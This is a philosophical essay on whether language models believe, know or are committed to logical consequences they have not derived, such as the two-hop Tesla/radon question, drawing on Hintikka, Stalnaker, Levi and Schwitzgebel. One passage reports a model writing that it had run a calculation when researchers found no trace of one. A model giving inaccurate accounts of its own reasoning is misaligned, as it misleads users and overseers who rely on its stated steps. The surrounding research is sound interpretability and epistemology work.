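# Whether language models can be credited with logical consequences they have not explicitly derived

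## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use these programs by asking them questions, and some questions can be answered only by combining facts. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which reports experiments on such questions, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and radon is the element with atomic number 86, meaning that its nucleus has 86 protons. Both facts may appear many times in a model's training text, even if no sentence there joins them and the model has never produced one that does. Does the model then already believe, or even know, that the answer is radon? If it replies "radon" when someone asks, has it worked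 that out?

A statement is a logical consequence of other statements, its premises, if it must be true whenever all of them are. In that case, the premises entail it. Let *a* be Tesla's age at death and *e*(*n*) the element with atomic number *n*. The premises *a* = 86 and *e*(86) = radon together entail *e*(*a*) = radon, though neither does alone. This relation holds whether or not anyone notices it, and it can hold even when a premise is false. If someone thinks that Tesla died at 87 and knows the periodic table, their premises entail that the element is francium. Researchers call a question with this structure a two-hop question because one hop leads from Tesla to 86 and another from 86 to radon. They call the unstated 86 the bridge entity.

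### How a model arrives at a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next, written P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁) in Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). These probabilities depend on the weights, a very large set of numbers, one for each connection in a network of simple units. Training gradually adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples, so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Further training teaches this text-completing model to answer questions and follow instructions. The weights don't change in ordinary use. The model stores whatever it retains about Tesla or the periodic table in the weights, not as a list of sentences that one could look up.

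The units are arranged in layers. Each input token enters as a list of numbers. Every layer revises these lists, partly by mixing in information from other tokens, and the last layer's output gives the probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a pass and produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. A model that must answer the Tesla question immediately therefore has one pass to produce "radon" (or its first piece, if the vocabulary splits the word), and the number 86 is not in the text at that point.

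The model may have learned the pairing directly. Suppose a trivia page in the training text said that Tesla lived for as many years as radon has protons. Training could then link the words of the question to "radon" without involving the number 86. This is the simplest kind of shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without using the premises. Greenblatt tried to make shortcuts unlikely by combining largely unrelated subjects, such as ages at death and chemical elements, and removed the question set from the public code so that it would not leak. The Tesla question is still on a public page, which makes it a slightly worse test for every model trained since it was posted.

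Or the model may chain the facts internally. Some layers retrieve 86 from the weights and later layers use it to retrieve radon, all before the first word of the answer. This is unwritten reasoning, which researchers also call latent reasoning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they found internal activity representing first that Dallas is in Texas, and then that Austin is the capital of Texas. A model that had only memorised the answer would not have needed the step through Texas. Other models can reason this way too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, no longer the newest of its line, got 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*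 (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

The remaining way is to write the steps out. If the model first produces the sentence "Tesla died at 86", then 86 is part of the input for every later pass, and the model only has to answer the one-hop question of which element has that atomic number. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) describes models as using such steps, called the chain of thought, to "externalize" reasoning. The most advanced models are trained to do this before they answer. However, a model may not have carried out every step it writes. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they could find no trace of one in its internal activity.

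### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

In all three cases so far, the facts come from the weights. A questioner can also put them in the prompt, the text the model receives. Greenblatt did this with Claude Opus 4.5, supplying a table for each hop (the winners of a Nobel Prize by year, for instance), so the model only had to match one entry with the next. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model made no mistakes on questions with two or three hops.

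The two set-ups test different things. If a model answers the plain Tesla question wrongly, it may have failed to retrieve the age, to retrieve the element, or to use the age to find the element. Including tables in the prompt mostly rules out the first two failures. It also makes success much less interesting, because success with the tables doesn't show whether the model can combine two stored facts that haven't been presented together.

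Premises also differ in whether they come from the model or the prompt. If a prompt begins "Suppose that Tesla died at 79", a competent model will answer "gold" without any change in what its weights encode about Tesla. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), draws two relevant distinctions. The first is between lasting attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person has even when asleep, and attitudes that are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode the lasting attitudes and the internal activity would encode the active ones. The second distinction is between believing something and supposing it for the sake of argument. If the model stores Tesla's real age at death, that is a candidate for a lasting belief, while the 79 in the prompt is a supposition that ends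 with the conversation.

Experimenters can also put a new fact into a model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. They often invent the fact, as Balesni and colleagues did, so that no earlier text could have contained it. Such a fact is in the weights, as Tesla's age is, but the model learned it differently and may not be able to use it in the same ways.

### What it might mean to credit a model with "radon"

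The word "credit" covers at least four different claims.

The weakest is that the model is committed to the consequence. Someone who asserts that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and then denies that the answer is radon, has gone wrong somewhere, and this is so even if the thought of combining the two had never occurred to them. Commitment in this sense concerns what one may consistently go on to say. It requires no event in the model at all. (Whether a language model is the kind of thing that can have commitments is another matter.)

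Saying that the model believes the answer is radon ascribes a state to it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state a belief is: an internal representation, a disposition to act in certain ways, or a mixture of the two. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss whether language models can be described as having beliefs, deal mostly with internal representations. A system does not seem to need a separate entry for every belief. Chalmers remarks that a system that believes *p* arguably believes *p or q* for every *q*, and no finite set of weights could hold all of those separately. Much of the dispute about radon is over how far belief extends beyond what a system stores.

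Knowledge requires truth and something that rules out luck. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) work out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would mean for a language model. The definitions exclude a lucky guess for different reasons. On one definition, a guess is not a belief, because a belief has to fit with other beliefs. On another, a guess lacks justification. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a derivation in written steps might give a model this justification.

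One of the five definitions makes consequences part of belief. Under it, a model believes *p* only if it has high confidence in *p* and in everything *p* implies, and believes nothing that implies *p* is false. Let *p* be the conjunction of the two premises about Tesla and radon. A model that answers "polonium" to the Tesla question then doesn't know even the conjunction, however reliably it states each half. This standard is surely too strict for ordinary purposes, since by it people would know very little. Another of the five definitions requires only the relevant consequences, and only with some probability. It is less strict, but applying it requires deciding whether radon is relevant to Tesla's life.

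Lastly, derivation concerns how the model reached its answer. A model has derived "radon" if some process in it, written out or not, led from the premises to the conclusion because of the premises' content, but not if it only recalled a remembered pairing.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as the Tesla question shows. Suppose a model answers "86" when asked for Tesla's age at death and "radon" when asked for element 86, but answers "polonium" when the questions are combined and it has to reply immediately. If the model is committed to anything, it is committed to radon. But it has not derived radon, and its answer is evidence against its believing that radon is correct. The same model might well answer correctly if allowed to write one line first.

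The model that picked up the pairing from the trivia page could have no figure for Tesla's age and still answer "radon" consistently, however the question is worded. If models believe anything, this one believes that the answer is radon. It may also know this, since people know many things only from reading them on a reliable page. But it has not derived the answer, and the two premises do not commit it to radon, because it lacks one of them.

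A model whose weights encode that Tesla died at 87, and which correctly derives "francium" from that, is in the opposite position. It has a belief, a derivation and a commitment, but no knowledge, because the conclusion is false. In the oddest case, two errors cancel. Suppose the model holds that Tesla died at 85 and that element 85 is radon (it is astatine). It combines these two falsehoods correctly and answers "radon". The answer is true and the model has derived it, yet hardly anyone would call this knowledge. The case resembles the examples the philosopher Edmund Gettier used to attack the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one that Fierro and colleagues recount, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There happens to be one, out of his sight.

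Under an ordinary accuracy score, the model with two cancelling errors gets a point and the model that said "francium" gets none, although both combined their premises equally well and the second had only one fact wrong. An answer taken from the trivia page also gets a point. The prompt that supposes Tesla died at 79 leads a model to derive "gold" even though the model does not believe he died at that age.

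### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term *quasi-belief*, which lets us discuss what a language model "believes" without assuming that it has a mind, as many people think real belief requires. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour lends itself, in the right way, to interpretation as that of a believer in *p*. Chalmers takes this condition from interpretivists, who hold that meeting it is enough for belief. Most philosophers disagree, and Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are ever real beliefs.

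Chalmers admits that a drawback of this device is how easily a system qualifies as having quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment if it carries a map. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the standard is too loose, because even ELIZA, a very basic early chatbot, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon also points out that telling a model to play a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs, and concludes that "quasi-belief" describes a prediction fitted to its context, not a psychological state.

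The ease of attributing quasi-beliefs seems harmless here. Someone who asks whether a model that has two facts thereby has a third needs a way to describe what the model has, and it does not matter much if vacuum cleaners also have quasi-beliefs to some degree. Unstable answers are a more serious problem. If a model answers "radon" to one wording of a question and "polonium" to the next, neither interpretation fits its behaviour very well. In the paper on interpretability, Chalmers says that stable answers suggest a belief, which is false if they are stably wrong, while answers that shift with the prompt suggest different judgments at different times. A single answer of "radon" is therefore weak evidence even for a quasi-belief.

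Chalmers argues that a user of a language model is best understood as talking to an entity tied to the conversation thread, rather than to the abstract model. If he is right, a premise that the user states and the model accepts is as much a part of the information this entity can draw on as a premise from the weights, even though it is not available in the next user's conversation.

Quasi-belief does not distinguish a derived answer from a remembered one, because it is defined by behaviour alone. A model that found "radon" on a trivia page may behave, across many questions, just like a model that reached it through the intermediate step 86. To tell the two apart, one has to change the premises and see whether the answer changes accordingly, or examine the model's internal activity.

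## Whether accepting the premises already commits a model to what follows

On the most generous view, anyone who believes the premises already believes what they entail. A model that has both facts about Tesla and radon would therefore believe that the answer is radon, even if no question had ever required it to combine them. Although this sounds extravagant, it follows in a few lines from the standard logic of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

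### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

Hintikka described an agent's knowledge by the possibilities it leaves open. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and an agent knows *p*, written K*p*, if *p* is true in every world still open. If someone knows that today is Friday or Saturday, it isn't Thursday in any world still open, so they know that it isn't Thursday.

This definition supports an axiom, which logicians call the distribution axiom:

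K(*p* → *q*) → (K*p* → K*q*)

If *p* → *q* and *p* are both true in every open world, then so is *q*. The definition also supports the rule that if *p* is a theorem of logic, then K*p*, because a theorem is true in every world, including the open ones. Now suppose that *p* entails *q*.

1. The conditional *p* → *q* is a theorem, because *p* entails *q*.
2. By the rule, K(*p* → *q*).
3. By the axiom, K*p* → K*q*.

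An agent who knows *p* therefore knows *q*, however long it would take to derive *q* from *p*, a property called logical omniscience. With two premises, the argument uses the axiom twice. The premises *a* = 86 and *e*(86) = radon together entail *e*(*a*) = radon, so an agent who knows the first knows that if the second is true, the answer is radon. If it also knows the second, it knows the answer. Logicians treat belief in much the same way, except that a belief may be false.

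The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made this picture into a theory of belief, on which a belief state is a set of possible worlds, and to believe *p* is to be in a state that contains no world where *p* is false. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article on Stalnaker's theory and its rivals, points out that the theory also makes believing *p* the same as believing *q* if the two are true in exactly the same worlds. Mathematical truths are true in all worlds, so on this theory a person who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 believes all of them.

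Saul Kripke argued that gold could not have had any atomic number but 79. If the same goes for radon and 86, then the premise about radon in the Tesla question is true in every possible world, and on this theory nobody can fail to believe it. Someone who has never heard of radon, but knows how old Tesla was, would therefore believe that the answer is radon. Stalnaker's usual reply to such cases is that the person lacks information about what the word "radon" refers to. That may be right, but it makes the person's ignorance about language rather than chemistry, and it is still unnatural to say, as the theory does, that they believe radon's atomic number is 86.

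### Why the picture does not describe real believers

The picture does not describe real believers. If it did, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would also believe every theorem that follows from them, but some people believe the axioms and nobody believes every theorem.

The derivation above establishes the first premise. One could quibble with the second, since few people have heard of the axioms, but on Stalnaker's theory the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 would work just as well. The remaining claim is that nobody believes every theorem. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls the opposite view absurd, and most philosophers would agree. The opposite view would also make it hard to see how anyone learns from a proof.

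However, nobody observes a missing belief directly. Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that the evidence consists of what people say and do, such as saying that they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, complaining about their change when they have miscounted it, or making a stupid move at chess. A defender of omniscience can accept this evidence but explain it differently. Perhaps the model that answers "polonium" believes that the answer is radon, and something goes wrong on the way to the output. This is plausible for a single slip, but much less so if the model fails whenever it has to combine the facts and has no trouble producing the word "radon" otherwise, because a belief that never appears in any answer explains nothing about the model.

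Stalnaker defends logical omniscience as an idealization. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, and the existence of friction doesn't refute them. A theory that uses beliefs to explain action may likewise ignore the work of deduction, so long as that work makes little difference to what the theory explains. But whether a model believes what it has not derived is a question about the very work that the idealization ignores. Omniscience can also be read as a standard for what agents should believe, which they often fail to meet. This reading survives the objection, but it credits the model only with an obligation to believe the consequences of its beliefs.

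### Separate belief states

Stalnaker also explained why real people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A person may be in two stable belief states at once, a condition philosophers call fragmentation, with each state guiding behaviour in its own kind of situation. If one premise belongs to one state and the second to the other, neither state has to contain the conclusion.

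Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turned the idea into a theory of decision. In one of their examples, a crossword solver has to complete an English word ending in MT. The solver knows how to spell "dreamt" and, if asked, would immediately say that it ends in MT, yet leaves the puzzle blank. Elga and Rayo represent such a person by a family of probability assignments, each coherent on its own, with one for each condition in which the person has to choose. The assignment for the direct question gives a high probability to the correct spelling of "dreamt", and the assignment for the blank puzzle does not.

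The description fits the polonium model rather well, since on the combined question the model behaves as if it lacked at least one of the facts it states separately. Under Elga and Rayo's theory, we would credit the model with both premises but not the conclusion, and we would not call it irrational in either condition where it does well.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* presents a serious objection from Bjerring and Tang, though. Suppose that a formula *s*₁ obviously entails *s*₂, that *s*₂ obviously entails *s*₃, and that a student can confirm both steps in one sitting. The student's probabilities must then satisfy P(*s*₁) ≤ P(*s*₂) and P(*s*₂) ≤ P(*s*₃), so P(*s*₁) ≤ P(*s*₃). By the theory's own standard, the student now has the information that *s*₁ entails *s*₃, although people often miss such things. By the same reasoning, the student has the information in any theorem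 whose proof is obvious line by line, however long the proof. Soysal similarly objects that a chess player has the rules and the position in one belief state for the whole game and still overlooks the winning move. Positing a new fragment for every oversight would be ad hoc.

When a model fails to combine two facts that it learned from unrelated texts, a natural explanation is fragmentation, meaning that the model holds the facts in separate states. This explanation is hard to defend when a questioner puts both facts in one prompt and the model still misses the consequence.

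*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a different explanation, using a machine that Stalnaker invented. The machine receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one of them is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. Together their states determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing in the machine responds to the sum. If a third component is added that compares A with B, the output varies with the sum. The original machine lacked a part that could use the information it already had, rather than having a second, conflicting belief state. The article also describes a machine that compares two formulas at a time. It detects that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, but not that *s*₁ entails *s*₃, a pattern that no assignment of probabilities to worlds could represent.

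I think this is the better account of the polonium model, at least as a hypothesis.

A forward pass may retrieve 86 in one layer but have no later layer that uses the number to look up an element, just as the first machine has no part that takes A and B as input. If the model writes "Tesla died at 86" before answering, it can then read the number from the text and look up the element. A separate question is how much processing a system may need before the information stops counting as its own.

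Other philosophers hold that one believes an answer relative to the question it answers. On this view, the model would believe "86" relative to one question and "radon" relative to another, but would have no belief relative to the combined question. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, accept that this avoids some of the problems of omniscience but argue that closely related ones return.

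### Logics that give less credit

Computer scientists wanted a weaker logic because no program can store or compute everything that follows from its data. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, kept omniscience for implicit belief, which covers whatever follows from what the agent believes, and gave explicit belief a logic of its own. Levesque replaced complete worlds with situations, which may leave a sentence undecided or support both it and its negation. Take the premises "Tesla died at 86" and "if Tesla died at 86, the answer is radon". If a situation supports both the first premise and its negation, the conditional's "if" part is false there as well as true, so the situation can support the conditional without supporting "the answer is radon". An agent can therefore explicitly believe both premises but not the conclusion. Under Levesque's logic, we could say that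 the polonium model believes only implicitly that the answer is radon. But explicit belief in this sense can still go beyond what is stored, since an agent who explicitly believes *p* also explicitly believes *p or q*.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, added an awareness condition, under which an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it and is also aware of it. If awareness means having the concepts, the condition doesn't help with the Tesla question. A model that can discuss Tesla, ages and elements is aware of everything in the conclusion, so it would count as explicitly believing that the answer is radon while answering "polonium". If awareness means having worked out that the sentence is true, the condition gives the right result only because whoever applies it has already specified what the model has worked out. Fagin and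 Halpern also proposed a logic of local reasoning, in which an agent is a "society of minds" with separate and possibly conflicting clusters of beliefs. This logic resembles fragmentation and faces the same difficulty with premises in a single prompt.

A more recent approach restricts belief by subject matter. Someone who knows that they locked the front door does not seem to know, just from that, that any future evidence to the contrary will be misleading. The philosopher Stephen Yablo attributes this to a change of subject, from the door to evidence. *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (Jago 2024) makes this idea exact by identifying a proposition with the states that make it true, where every part of such a state must be relevant to the proposition's truth. An agent's whole belief state is one large proposition, and the agent believes *A* if *A* is part of it in the way that *p* is part of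 *p and q*. Someone who believes *p* therefore need not believe *p or q*, because *q* may introduce a new subject. Someone who believes *p and q* does believe both *p* and *q*, and someone who believes both also believes *p and q*.

Jago's logic also blocks the step from *p* and *if p then q* to *q* because, like Levesque's, it allows states that make *p* both true and false. So the model gets no automatic credit for radon. But the logic treats two sentences as the same belief if a few standard rearrangements, such as multiplying out "and" over "or", can turn one into the other. If thirty claims of the form *this or that* are joined with "and", multiplying them out gives a list of 2³⁰ alternatives, more than a billion, and whoever believes the short version counts as believing the long one. A logic that limits belief by subject matter rather than difficulty will therefore give credit for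 some very hard consequences and withhold it for some easy ones.

### Commitment without belief

The philosopher Isaac Levi kept deductive closure but applied it to what a person is committed to believing. *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is the father of Joe and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. From that moment Jones is committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't noticed. Noticing it leaves his commitments unchanged and improves only his performance, meaning the degree to which he lives up to them. Levi distinguishes three things that "Jones believes it" can mean: that he is committed to it, that he has the dispositions that go with believing it, or that he has shown those dispositions, for instance by saying so.

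Logical omniscience is more plausible as a claim about commitment than as a claim about belief. Lapses of memory and limits on computation explain why Jones doesn't draw every consequence of what he accepts, but he is still committed to those consequences. The commitment doesn't oblige him to accept them, because he can give up a premise instead. A model that has the two facts about Tesla and radon might derive their consequence and then revise the premise about Tesla's age.

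Olsson (2006) argues in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* that a theory of commitments would be empty unless taking on a commitment made the agent at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. This is hard to measure in people but easy to test in models, by comparing how often a model correctly answers a question that combines two facts when it has both and when it lacks one. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions suggests that having the facts helps, although remembered pairings could account for some of the successes.

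Robert Brandom also treats beliefs as commitments, which he thinks arise in conversation. On his account, someone who asserts something takes on responsibility for justifying it and for what follows from it. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives his example that anyone committed to a plane figure's being rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. Weaker inferences only entitle someone to the conclusion. A red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to expect a storm, but a rising barometer can remove that entitlement. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping.

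Levi's and Brandom's views differ on facts that a model has stored but never stated. On Levi's view a belief is enough, so the stored premises would commit the model to what follows if they are beliefs at all. On Brandom's view of assertion, the model's statements "Tesla died at 86" and "element 86 is radon" would commit it, and only in the conversation where it made them. A supposition such as "Suppose that Tesla died at 79" would commit it to no more than a conditional.

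*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model cannot bear commitments of either kind. Its outputs lead people to keep score, but the model does not keep score itself, because scorekeeping requires taking part in a practice where each side assesses and answers to the other. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that, in practice, readers may use a model's overstated claim as a premise in their own reasoning, and nobody will hold the model accountable for where that leads. In Levi's version, a committed agent is obliged to take steps to improve its performance, which a model with fixed weights can't do from one conversation to the next. Its developers can, which suggests that the obligation is theirs.

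But much of what people do to hold a speaker to a commitment also works with a model. A user can point out that its last answer conflicts with two earlier ones, ask for reasons, and get a correction or a withdrawal. The model can also improve its performance within the conversation by writing out the steps. Whether it then takes part in Brandom's practice or only produces text that fits it depends on what the practice requires, which is not very clear even for people. Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that Brandom's commitments cannot be analogous to obligations, though Brandom claims they are, and doubts that they are normative at all.

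A weaker sense of commitment is enough for judging a model's answers. The sentences a model has produced entail other sentences, and anyone can check whether its next answer agrees with them. In this sense, a model that has stated both premises is committed to the answer "radon". The same is true of an encyclopedia and what its sentences entail, though nobody thinks an encyclopedia has undertaken anything. This kind of commitment is a fact about the statements, and it leaves open whether the model believes the conclusion.

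### Closure and the definitions of knowledge

Philosophers who defend epistemic closure usually mean something much weaker than omniscience. A common version is that if someone knows *p*, knows that *p* entails *q*, and comes to believe *q* by deducing it from *p*, then they know *q*. Even this version has opponents, such as Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. People with hands would not believe they had them if they had lost them in an accident. But if they were handless brains in a vat, fed with false experiences, they would still believe that they were not. So on Nozick's account they can know that they have hands without knowing that they are not handless brains in a vat. Both sides are arguing about conclusions that someone has drawn, and the version of closure that most philosophers find attractive does not credit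 a model with knowledge of radon until it has made the deduction.

Uncertainty creates a further problem when there are several premises. If a model gives each of ten independent premises a probability of 95%, the probability that all of them are true is only about 60%. A perfect reasoner could therefore be confident of every premise and still be rightly unsure of the conclusion. This can't happen with a single premise, because a consequence of *p* is always at least as probable as *p*.

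Fierro and colleagues give two definitions of knowledge that include closure. The strict one, which covers all consequences, is based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is true belief. The other, which covers only relevant consequences, is based on J. L. Austin and treats knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions.

Fierro and colleagues test both definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the strict definition the model did not know that they are mammals. On the predictive definition it did, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. The strict verdict seems harsh, because in ordinary English that sentence allows exceptions, as "birds fly"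 does, and many zoologists would not object to it.

The same paper reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. They rated statements of the five definitions on a scale of 1 to 5. In the table, "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2, and "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Knowledge is … | Consequences required | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
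|---|---|---|---|
| true belief | all | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | none | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that one cannot analyse further | none | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| true belief reached through intellectual virtue | none | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that leads to correct predictions | relevant ones | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

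The survey did not mention closure, so its results do not show that philosophers reject it, even though most disliked the predictive definition and nearly half disliked the one based on true belief. Fierro and colleagues left closure out for brevity, and suggest that some philosophers may have disagreed with the true-belief definition because closure was missing. They also suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of the predictive definition misled people.

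Respondents were also asked whether language models know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said that the models of the time did and 54% said that they did not. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

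## The difference between believing something and being ready to conclude it

People seem to believe some consequences of their beliefs that they have never thought about, though nobody believes all of them. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes there are fewer than 100. In that case she seems to believe there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and fewer than 16,423,300.6. She would agree to any of these if asked, and would be surprised to learn that one was false. She also relies on them. If she were expecting 200 guests, she would buy more beer without wondering whether she already had 100 bottles.

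This is awkward for representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it, in a form that guides reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor thought these representations were sentences in an inner language of thought. But Cynthia can't store infinitely many sentences about beer, and leaving out those that involve large numbers hardly helps. Schwitzgebel imagines that her beliefs about the beer in one fridge vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each. That makes a billion beliefs, and storing even 1% of them would take 10 million representations.

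### What one can quickly derive

Representationalists such as Hartry Field and William Lycan, who wrote about the problem in 1978 and 1986, could answer it by distinguishing explicit beliefs, whose content the believer stores, from tacit beliefs, whose content the believer doesn't store but can quickly derive from explicit ones. If Cynthia stores only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can derive at once that there are fewer than five. Since she knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, she can also derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief*, which cites Field and Lycan on this point, explicit belief has a sharp boundary because a believer either stores the content or doesn't, but tacit belief has no exact limit because quickness is a matter of degree.

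Daniel Dennett also suggested quick derivability as a test, but one of his own examples does not meet it. A chess program nearly always tries to get its queen out early. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, but none includes that instruction or anything from which one could quickly derive it. The habit results from all the strategies together. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) connects such cases with Dennett's view that beliefs need not be internal states that cause behaviour. Few philosophers would credit the program with a belief about its queen, but a person could have a belief in the same way. Representationalists can accommodate this by accepting any belief-like pattern of behaviour as belief, but doing so more or less gives up representationalism.

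Another way to avoid storing a billion sentences is to store something like a map. A map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than ten planets, fewer than eleven, and so on, without a separate entry for each. If someone redraws a mountain farther north, its distance from the coast changes automatically. If beliefs are stored this way, many of their consequences need no extra step. But this covers only consequences about things on the same map, and it would be odd for one map to show both Tesla's life and the periodic table. The view also has trouble explaining how people hold conflicting beliefs, because one map can't easily show a mountain in two places.

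### Whether 112 is divisible by 3

A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a second or two, so by the test of quick derivability they believed it all along. Schwitzgebel disagrees. He thinks that unless you spend a lot of time on divisibility, you don't believe that 112 is not divisible by 3 until you have added the digits. Before that, you are only disposed to believe it.

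Robert Audi drew this distinction in 1994, between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one a person already holds, as a sleeper still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a question merely brings it to mind. Someone with only a disposition to believe doesn't hold the belief yet but would form it on considering the matter. Both people give the right answer when asked, perhaps equally fast.

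Whether someone accepts a claim is therefore a poor test of whether they already believed it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates tacit belief with the claim that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which most people have never considered but would accept immediately. Most people who know the digit rule would also accept the claim about 112, after a moment's thought.

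It is better to separate the cases by what people rely on and what surprises them. A teacher who knows the rule might plan an outing for 112 pupils in teams of three, print 37 team lists, and be surprised to find one pupil left over. She could have worked this out beforehand, but she didn't believe it, or she would have planned differently. Cynthia, by contrast, would never plan a party on the assumption that she had 100 beers. The boundary is still vague, as Schwitzgebel admits, and a representationalist may reply that tacit belief covers only conclusions that need no calculation. But even comparing four with 16,423,300.6 must take a little processing.

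### One stored contradiction

Schwitzgebel also objects that a single conflict among someone's stored beliefs would make them tacitly believe everything. Suppose a person stores both *p* and not-*p*, and let *q* be any sentence. The sentence *p or q* follows from *p*, and since not-*p* rules out the first alternative, *q* follows. The derivation has two short steps, so it is about as quick as adding the digits of 112.

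Language models contradict themselves fairly often. Schwitzgebel reports in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that in March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. A contradiction entails every proposition. So if both statements about iron expressed stored beliefs, and the model tacitly believed everything its stored beliefs entailed, it would also have believed that Tesla is still alive.

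One could resist this by appealing to fragmentation again, but that explanation seems less plausible here because Claude's two statements about iron were a few lines apart in the same answer. It may fit an example from the philosopher David Lewis, which Drayson recounts in *The fragmented mind*. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. Lewis's explanation was that the beliefs belonged to different fragments, so he never believed all three at once.

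A representationalist might do better to count as tacit beliefs only what a believer would actually conclude, rather than everything logic permits. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves usually look for the mistake instead of inferring that Tesla is alive, and Claude's answer also ended with the right element. With this restriction, a single contradiction no longer makes someone count as believing everything. But tacit belief then becomes whatever someone would quickly conclude on considering the matter, which is what Audi calls a disposition to believe. The sentence about 112 therefore counts as a belief again.

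### Acting and reacting as a believer would

Schwitzgebel's own account, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), does not divide beliefs into stored and derived ones. It compares beliefs to character traits. To be hot-tempered is to get angry at small provocations, to cool off slowly, and so on, and there is no further fact about whether one is "really" hot-tempered. Similarly, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be ready to say so, to look there when one wants a beer, to feel surprise if there is none, and to draw conclusions such as that there is beer in the house. No single one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central those are, the more appropriate it is to say that the person has the belief.

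On this account, Cynthia can have infinitely many beliefs about beer without storing each one separately, because one pattern of behaviour and feeling fits them all. The teacher, by contrast, has only a small part of the pattern that goes with believing that 112 is not divisible by 3.

The account allows for excuses. A man may deny having any beer because he doesn't want to share it, but he still believes it is there. Schwitzgebel thinks that distraction and bad reasoning are weaker excuses and often leave it vague what someone believes. The polonium model has something of an excuse, because it has to answer in a single pass. But drawing conclusions is part of believing, so its failure also counts a little against saying that it believes the premises.

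Representationalists object that all this describes the effects of belief and leaves out the cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, for example, think a scientific account should describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that a theory tied to the human mechanism would exclude aliens and machines from the start. He adds that "because" doesn't always introduce a mechanism, since we can say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

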